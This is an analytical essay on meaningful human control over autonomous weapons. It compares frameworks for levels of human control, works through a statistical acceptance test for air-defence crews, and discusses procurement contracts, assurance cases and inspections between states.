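A single set of limits can hardly suit both a missile-defence gun and a munition that searches for trucks. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) therefore proposed rules that tie the required level of human control to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They used a five-level scale adapted from Sharkey, as did their earlier essay *Filling the Empty Box*.

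| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of the original mission, with no further human involvement |

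The default is L1 or L2. A weapon may operate with less human control only if states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest L4 for weapons that only defend against incoming objects such as rockets. They suggest L3 for targets that people chose during planning, and for targets with people inside in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or swarming, are reasons to require control closer to L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the area and time are so tightly limited that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

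Both teams' loitering munitions could pass under the December draft, so they are a useful test of these rules. The mission is offensive, and the targets are crewed mobile launchers whose positions are unknown at launch. The munitions circle for up to three hours, searching countryside with villages and farm traffic. No exception applies, so the rules require L1 or L2.

Team B's munition operates at L5 and fails. More surprisingly, Team A's also fails. Its software selects a truck and asks the operator to approve the strike, which is only L3. Team A could reach L2 by displaying every possible launcher in view and having the operator choose. This would help when there are several candidates, because the operator would have to compare them, but if only one truck is in view, choosing it is the same as approving it.

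The exception for places without civilians would allow L3 over an empty desert, and Team A might pass. But its munition also loiters, which raises the requirement again, and the rules don't specify which factor takes priority. The sample rules also keep some vague qualifiers. One rule applies in a "sufficiently structured scenario", which a drafter would still have to define, perhaps as a place with no road or settlement where surveillance has found no civilians for 24 hours (an illustrative definition).

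The history of Britain's Brimstone missile supports a strict default. Brimstone can search for targets inside a "kill box", an area that an operator has marked out. An early version could work only this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the kill-box mode as a borderline case and would not include it among the exceptions, because the missile in effect chooses the target. But they regard a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks as human targeting, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The chair made a similar distinction five years later.

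The strict default also changes who benefits from a deadlock. At present, a state that opposes a numerical limit can block it by withholding consent. If the default were already in force and exceptions needed consensus, that state would need every other state's agreement for an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer their approach to the ICRC's for a related reason, since the ICRC would allow, under constraints, whatever its prohibitions did not cover. But states would first have to agree to the default, and those that now block limits have little reason to do so.

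### Objections to fixed limits

Some cut-offs look arbitrary, since a tenth submunition makes a shell illegal but adds little to the danger of nine. States could instead derive their limits from the harm they are trying to prevent. If they accepted no more than 0.2 expected wrong strikes per mission, the formula above would limit A × T to 0.2 / (r × e), which is 20 square kilometre-hours with the same figures. A commander could search 20 square kilometres for one hour or five square kilometres for four. On an empty sea, where r might be 0.001, the limit would rise to 4,000 square kilometre-hours. This partly answers China's point about different battles. But the commander would have to estimate r during a war, and few governments would want to sign a document specifying how many wrong strikes they accept.

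Designers and commanders will also push any rule to its limit or find ways around it. The cluster-munition criteria limit the submunitions in each weapon but not the number of weapons a battery fires. Similarly, a commander with a limit of 20 square kilometres for each munition could launch five side by side and search 100. Drafters can prevent this by applying the limits to everything one commander authorises for one operation, and the December draft's phrase "scale of the operation" would allow that reading. The M85 case suggests that drafters should also base the count on what people at risk face, which includes every bomblet left on the ground, whether or not it armed.

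Published limits could help an enemy. If enemy soldiers know that a munition shuts down after an hour, they can hide their launchers for an hour, and if they know it stops after five attacks, they can put out five cheap decoys. States could publish only a maximum and keep the setting for each mission secret. That would protect a commander who varies the setting, for example from 40 minutes one day to an hour the next, but it would help little if missions usually needed the full hour. Inspectors would also need confidential records to check the actual settings, and many armies would resist giving them access.

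Fixed limits become outdated when they refer to a particular technology. The 1907 rule covered contact mines, so it did not mention the magnetic mines that Germany laid in 1939, which explode without touching a ship. The requirement for eight grams of iron remains useful because deminers still use metal detectors. But it covers only anti-personnel mines, and an attempt to extend a similar requirement to anti-vehicle mines failed to win consensus in 2006. A new treaty could define its limits by effects, such as the time after which a weapon must be harmless, and put the figures in an annex that states review every few years. However, states could also use these reviews to loosen the limits, as the Pentagon did with its deadline.

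Russia rejects this approach. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, it said that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The claim about harm has some force, because an army that may not send a precise munition into a large area might shell that area with unguided artillery instead. But the rule of precautions already counts against choosing the less accurate weapon, and a state that believes its munition is safer could publish the trials that show it.

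### What happens to information, time and training

Limits on area and duration reduce how much a commander needs to learn after launch. Suppose that new groups of civilians arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. The chance that none arrive during the mission is e^(−0.01 × A × T), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This chance is 5% for 100 square kilometres over three hours, but 95% for ten square kilometres over half an hour. The limits make adequate information less likely to go out of date, but the commander still has to know who was there at the start.

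Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature also makes some information unnecessary. The limit would have kept an autonomous weapon from attacking the white Corolla in Kabul, because an ordinary car is not military by nature, however suspicious its driver's behaviour looks. It might not have protected the school in Minab, because a weapon that took its targets from the outdated record would have made the same mistake.

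Fixed limits have less effect on time. A cap on engagements forces a pause until somebody authorises more attacks, and a limit on duration stops a plan from running for long without a fresh decision. Neither determines how long whoever decides spends thinking. A commander could renew the authorisation in two seconds, so "sufficient time" needs its own measure, both for renewals and for planning before launch.

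Fixed limits do not reduce the need for training. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries were defending known areas and each shootdown was a single engagement, so tight limits on area and number of engagements would not have prevented them. A rule that Patriot may fire only at missiles would not have helped either, because in both cases the system had identified the aircraft as a missile. Operators still needed the training to doubt that identification.

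## Testing the operator and the machine together

A state can keep a phrase such as "properly trained" in its rules and attach a test that shows whether a crew meets it. The test has to cover the crew and the weapon together, because separate tests can favour the worse combination. In a hypothetical case, 2% of Weapon X's recommendations are wrong, and its display is so confusing that operators catch only half of those errors. Weapon Y is wrong 4% of the time, but its operators catch 90% of the errors. A buyer who tested only the software would choose X, even though operators would approve a wrong target in 1% of cases with X and 0.4% with Y.

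### Breaking control into five parts

A tester first needs to know what human control consists of. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik collected statements from 2013 to 2021 in which governments, international organisations, campaign groups and academics named conditions for human control. Kwik gave each statement equal weight, regardless of source, and sorted them into six categories from a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund. Kwik then merged some categories and split others, ending with five "facets". Kwik also looked for phrases such as "is linked to" and "would require" to see which conditions depend on others.

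Awareness means understanding the weapon, the place, and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to interfere. Weaponeering, the military term for choosing the means of attack, includes deciding not to use an autonomous weapon. Context control covers the limits a commander sets on targets, area and time, and sometimes a live link to a supervisor. Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of the other three. A commander who understands a weapon and limits its use can foresee what it will do, and so can fairly answer for the decision to launch it.

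Kwik does not propose tests, but each facet suggests one.

| Facet | A possible test | What Kwik leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask commanders what the weapon will do in unfamiliar scenes | How much reconnaissance the law demands, and how much transparency designers must provide |
| Weaponeering | Include missions where the right answer is not to launch | Which legal principles decide the choice |
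| Context control | Compare the limits commanders enter with those an expert panel would set | Whether a live link is always necessary |
| Predictability | Compare commanders' forecasts with the results of trials | How accurate a forecast must be |
| Accountability | Check that records show who decided and what they knew | How knowledge and limits translate into legal liability |

The three qualifiers fit this scheme unevenly. Awareness consists mostly of information, and training is one way to prepare people to understand the weapon. Time comes up mainly because a supervisor needs it for a live link to be more than a formality.

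The framework sets no pass marks, partly because Kwik built it from what the statements had in common, and people who agree that a commander must understand the weapon may still disagree about how well they must understand it. The live link was the only condition that some sources actively opposed, so Kwik included it with a caveat.

Commanders who find a weapon hard to understand can compensate by restricting it more tightly. A comprehension score that is good enough over an empty sea may therefore be too low beside a town, so each pass mark should apply to one weapon on one mission. But restrictions can't make up for every gap in understanding, because a commander who doesn't know that the software confuses ambulances with army trucks won't know which limit to set.

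### Deciding in advance, and commanding instead of controlling

Some weapons act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. For both kinds, Devitt suggests that commanders write an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directive that tells doctors which treatments a patient wants if the patient becomes unable to decide. Commanders would first work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator can slow down a fast weapon so that people can examine each decision, or speed up a long undersea patrol so that they stay alert.

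The comparison with medicine is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas commanders decide about other people, who have not consented. A doctor can also notice when the situation differs from the one the patient had in mind, while a weapon applies whatever its programmers encoded. Devitt offers a method without specifying legal requirements or operational limits, and leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a contract.

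A directive would at least give testers something to check. They could show its signatories, say, 50 new simulated situations, ask each signatory whether the weapon should attack, and then run the weapon in the same situations. If the weapon attacks when the signatories said it should not, either the software is faulty or the directive fails to express what they wanted. If the signatories disagree, the directive is probably too vague to program.

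Hepworth and colleagues go further and want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They think "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Their model is mission command, which many Western armies say they practise. Under mission command, a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role.

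Mission command realistically describes how one officer might direct 200 drones, since nobody could steer them all. But it depends on trust, which officers build by training with subordinates who can ask what an order means or refuse an unlawful one. With a machine, test results have to replace much of that trust. A machine with more freedom can also go wrong in more situations, so moving from control to command requires more testing. "The commander's intent" is no easier to test than "adequate information" until somebody decides how to score whether an action matched it.

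Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human judgement as exercised throughout a system's life. Designers use it when they choose training data and lay out the display, and commanders use it when they decide whether, where and for how long to use the weapon. Operators guide, monitor and stop the weapon, but in some ways they have the least control. The article therefore calls on states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. It leaves open whether states can agree on common standards for testing.

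If that account is right, an operator's failure in a test may be the designer's fault. Testers can check this by giving similar crews different versions of the display. They should also test commanders, and include some missions on which the weapon should not be launched.

### A worked acceptance test

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina of the UN institute UNIDIR, provides fictional military situations for states to analyse. In scenario AIR-302, high-speed drones threaten an airbase belonging to a state called Alpha. The details and numbers that follow are illustrative additions to that scenario.

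Alpha defends the base with a battery of interceptors that can detect, classify and attack objects without an operator. In the mode under test, the battery recommends each launch and fires only if a two-person crew approves. Helicopters from a nearby hospital and Alpha's own drones return through the same airspace. A drafter has to turn the three qualifiers into requirements for this battery on this mission, and the crews must meet each requirement with 95% confidence.

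| Qualifier | Requirement | Result needed from 29 crews |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | At least 80% of crews can explain the situation and predict the battery's next action | At least 28 crews answer every question correctly |
| Sufficient time | Crews make at least 95% of decisions within 25 seconds | No more than 20 late decisions out of 580 |
| Proper training: wrong recommendations | Crews reject at least 90% | All 29 rejected |
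| Proper training: correct recommendations | Crews accept at least 95% | No more than 18 rejected out of 551 |

The crew's 25-second deadline comes from the drone's flight time. A drone flying at 150 metres a second takes 60 seconds to cover the nine kilometres between detection and the latest launch point. The battery takes 10 seconds to process the radar signal, which leaves 50 seconds. Two drones may arrive together, so the crew has 25 seconds for each.

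Persi Paoli and colleagues describe each operational variable in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Three variables, such as civilian air traffic, radio interference and the reliability of intelligence, therefore give 27 combinations. Spreading 29 crews over them leaves about one crew per combination, so the results describe average performance across all the combinations. To show a 90% rejection rate under heavy jamming, Alpha needs 29 wrong recommendations in that condition.

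The tester draws lots among the crews who will operate the battery, including recent arrivals, and tests some at the end of a night shift. The manufacturer's demonstration team does not take part. The test needs many crews because results from the same crew are not independent. Suppose Alpha has only ten crews, gives each three wrong recommendations, and finds a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same crew. The 30 trials then give about as much information as 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or 19, independent ones. Even if the crews rejected all 30 recommendations, the test would support a rejection rate of only about 85%.

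To measure comprehension, the tester freezes the simulation at a random moment in a separate session, as in SAGAT, and asks each crew what the object is, why the battery has classified it as hostile, what the battery will do if the crew does nothing, and which information on the screen is out of date. A crew passes only if it answers all four questions correctly. With only 29 crews, at least 28 (97%) must pass to show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of all crews would.

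**Planting the errors.** Each of the 29 crews then receives 20 recommendations, one of them wrong, for a total of 580 recommendations and 29 errors. The tester takes the errors from mistakes the battery has made before, such as labelling a medical helicopter as an attack drone. The other instruments must show enough evidence for an alert crew to discover the error, or the test would measure only luck. Each session also includes one attacking drone that the battery fails to flag. Crews need a separate pass mark for noticing these drones, because training did not reduce omissions of this kind in Skitka's experiment.

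Errors in the battery's recommendations should be rare during the test, because crews who expect one every few recommendations will suspect every recommendation. Even one error in 20 may be far more than crews see in service, where the battery could go weeks without one. The test may therefore make crews look more alert than they usually are.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading the planted errors over months of routine simulator sessions without announcing which sessions count. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. At an airbase, however, a crew might fire at a planted target, so the launchers must be disconnected. A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of dying if a drone gets through. Passing is therefore better evidence that crews can recognise the errors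 than that they will do so under attack.

If all 29 crews reject the wrong recommendation, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that crews would reject at least 90% of wrong recommendations in the long run. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of 29 rejections in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%, just below the usual 5% cut-off.

As in trials of the weapon itself, a plan that allows no misses fails many good crews.

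| Plan | Chance of passing if the true rejection rate is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 trials, no misses | 23% | 75% |
| 61 trials, up to two misses | 41% | 98% |

Both plans show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, but the fairer one would need 61 crews, and Alpha may not have that many.

Suppose 27 of the 29 crews reject the wrong recommendation, one approves it, and one is still hesitating when the time runs out. The battery holds fire in the last case, but the tester should not count it as a rejection, because the crew had not recognised the error. The crews' score is 93%, but from 29 crews the tester can conclude only that the true rate is probably at least about 80%, so they fail this requirement.

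The comprehension answers may help explain why. If several crews wrongly believed that the battery had checked the helicopter against the hospital's flight plans, the designer could add "flight plan not checked" to the label. Alpha would then repeat the test with new errors and crews who had not seen the old ones.

The numbers also apply only to the mixture of errors the tester planted. If the 29 errors were of five kinds, with about six of each, rejecting all six misidentified helicopters would support a rejection rate of only 61% for that kind of error.

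### Tests that suppliers can learn

A supplier that knows about the helicopter might make every helicopter flash on the screen. This would help with helicopters but not with a light aircraft that the battery also misidentifies as a drone. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), similarly recognises that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

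The US Department of Defense has a partial answer in its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024). The department tells its testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developer's data, and to withhold it from the developer. The set should include unfamiliar and misleading inputs and grow over time. For the airbase, Alpha could publish the general scenario but keep the planted errors secret and use each error only once.

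Under the manual, testers must also evaluate much of what the worked test measures. This includes how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. But DoD sets no pass marks for any of this, and the manual mainly covers systems that learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and systems that learn by trial and error until test methods for them mature.

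An army may have run a full test of operator and machine together in secret, but DoD's manual contains no results from one, and neither Persi Paoli and colleagues nor SIPRI's 2026 report on military procurement presents a completed one. The closest published evidence is the West Point experiment on aircraft identification, but it had no pass mark and the cadets were not operating a weapon.

### The choices behind the numbers

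Someone still has to choose the 90% figure. Suppose the battery makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are wrong. Crews who reject 90% of the wrong ones will approve two attacks on the wrong aircraft. If they accept 95% of the 980 correct recommendations, they will also reject 49 attacks on real drones, though other defences may stop some of those drones.

More cautious crews might reject 95% of the wrong recommendations but accept only 93% of the correct ones. They would approve one wrong attack a year instead of two, and let about 20 more drones past the battery. Testers can measure this trade-off, but they can't determine how many drone hits on the base are acceptable to avoid shooting down one helicopter. That depends on who is in the helicopter, what the drones would hit, and how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians.

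Cost also affects the choice. Showing a 99% rejection rate would take 299 trials without a miss, so Alpha may settle for 90% largely because it can find 29 crews. That could be reasonable for a base in a desert, but officials should admit that the budget helped to set the standard. The choice of a 95% confidence level also divides the risk of a misleading result between the people under the flight path and the supplier. Raising it would better protect those people but make the supplier more likely to fail a test that its product deserved to pass.

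### How a test becomes a condition of purchase

UNIDIR's scenario compendium, the *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026), describes a war between a state called Alpha and its neighbour, with ten situations on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. It also covers a separate war against an armed group. Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately leave out particular weapons, doctrines and rules of engagement. Each state adds its own and labels them as additions, so that others can still compare results.

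They suggest an exercise in eight steps:

1. Define the aim.
2. Choose a scenario.
3. Fix the starting conditions.
4. Choose a way of using the weapon.
5. Analyse the legal, operational and technical questions.
6. Change the conditions and look again.
7. Compare the results.
8. Record the findings.

Participants can also work backwards from a mission to technical requirements, such as how accurate the sensors must be or how an operator can override the weapon. A procurement office could use this step to draft requirements like those for the airbase. The exercise provides no legal conclusions, so it provides no pass marks. It is a discussion among lawyers, officers and engineers, so somebody would have to turn the scenario into a simulation before testing crews.

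Earlier UNIDIR research gives some reason to think states might accept shared scenarios. It found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons and IHL come from older disagreements about IHL itself. States were not ready to agree on one interpretation, but they were interested in practical measures for complying with the law. Two states that disagree about what "control" means could still both measure how often their crews reject a wrong recommendation.

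In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that armed forces turn their principles into requirements that they can test and write into a contract. Armed forces should do this before inviting bids, they argue, because adding requirements later is expensive. Their SIPRI report draws on policy documents, a closed workshop and interviews with officials and other experts. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. Each state would need its own experts, or outside evaluators it trusts, to check suppliers' claims.

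These recommendations would define most of what a phrase like "adequate information" does not specify, though Goussac and Boulanin leave the numbers to states. The main obstacle is the pressure they describe on armed forces to buy AI faster. They also find it hard to establish how states apply their commitments to responsible AI in the quicker procedures. A test with 29 crews takes time to organise, and an army at war may reasonably prefer an imperfect battery now to a tested one next year. It could buy a few immediately, restrict their use, and make the larger order depend on the test.

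A contract for joint performance would also cause disputes. If crews fail, the supplier will blame their training and the army will blame the display. The contract could specify how many hours of training crews receive before the test and make the supplier responsible for the result once they have completed those hours. This would give the supplier a reason to build a display that ordinary crews can understand, although the supplier might try to influence which crews take part.

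An assurance case could bring the evidence together in a structured argument for a claim. For the airbase, the main claim might be that crews using this battery will very rarely shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Supporting claims would cover the battery's error rate, the crews' rejection rate, and how closely the test matched the real airspace, each with its evidence and assumptions. When the software changes, engineers can see which claims the evidence no longer supports.

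An assurance case can also end up justifying what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A state could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for evidence against the main claim.

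Decision logs can show whether crews behave in service as they did in the test. They should record each recommendation, what the screen showed, when the crew decided and what it chose. Suppose crews rejected 8% of recommendations in the test but reject only 1% after six months at the base. The battery may have improved, or the crews may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by comparing a random sample of approvals with the original radar data. For long, quiet missions, Devitt suggests a logbook that condenses uneventful periods and highlights changes or ambiguities. That would help people follow a mission, but investigators would still need the full record because the software might have condensed an important event.

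Before approving a weapon, legal reviewers could ask for the test results and consider the comprehension score and rejection rate when deciding whether operators had adequate information and proper training. But Goussac and Boulanin point out that the treaty duty to carry out reviews binds only some states and applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare. The treaty does not define "new", so a state could treat a weapon as the same one after a major software update. A contract or national rule could prevent this by specifying which changes require a new test and review.

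### Secrecy and checks between states

Alpha would probably keep detailed results secret, because an enemy could use them to exploit its crews' weaknesses. It could safely publish more about its method, including how many crews it tested, how it chose them and what pass marks it used, and could also say whether the crews passed. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was demanding, but they would have to trust Alpha about the result.

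States can compare their standards without revealing a weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues intend their scenarios partly to help governments see where their readings of the law agree and differ. Goussac and Boulanin describe legal reviews as a way to build confidence between states, and want the international talks to cover procurement because each state is now working out these questions alone. Such exchanges would show what another government says it requires, but not whether its crews meet the requirement.

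Foreign inspectors could watch a test. They might bring sealed scenarios, choose the crews at random from a list, and count the rejections without seeing the source code. Alpha could also give them a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit to the airbase, inspectors could check that the software in the battery there had the same fingerprint as the software they saw tested.

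A determined state could still cheat by leaving its weakest crews off the list, or by installing the approved software for the visit and replacing it afterwards. Missile inspectors can look for large objects that are hard to hide, but a battery can switch from requiring approval to firing by itself in seconds, with no visible change. Allies who already share radar data and train together could make good use of these inspections, because they have little reason to deceive one another and would suffer from one another's mistakes. Rivals would learn less, and few would let foreign officers near a working air defence system during a war.
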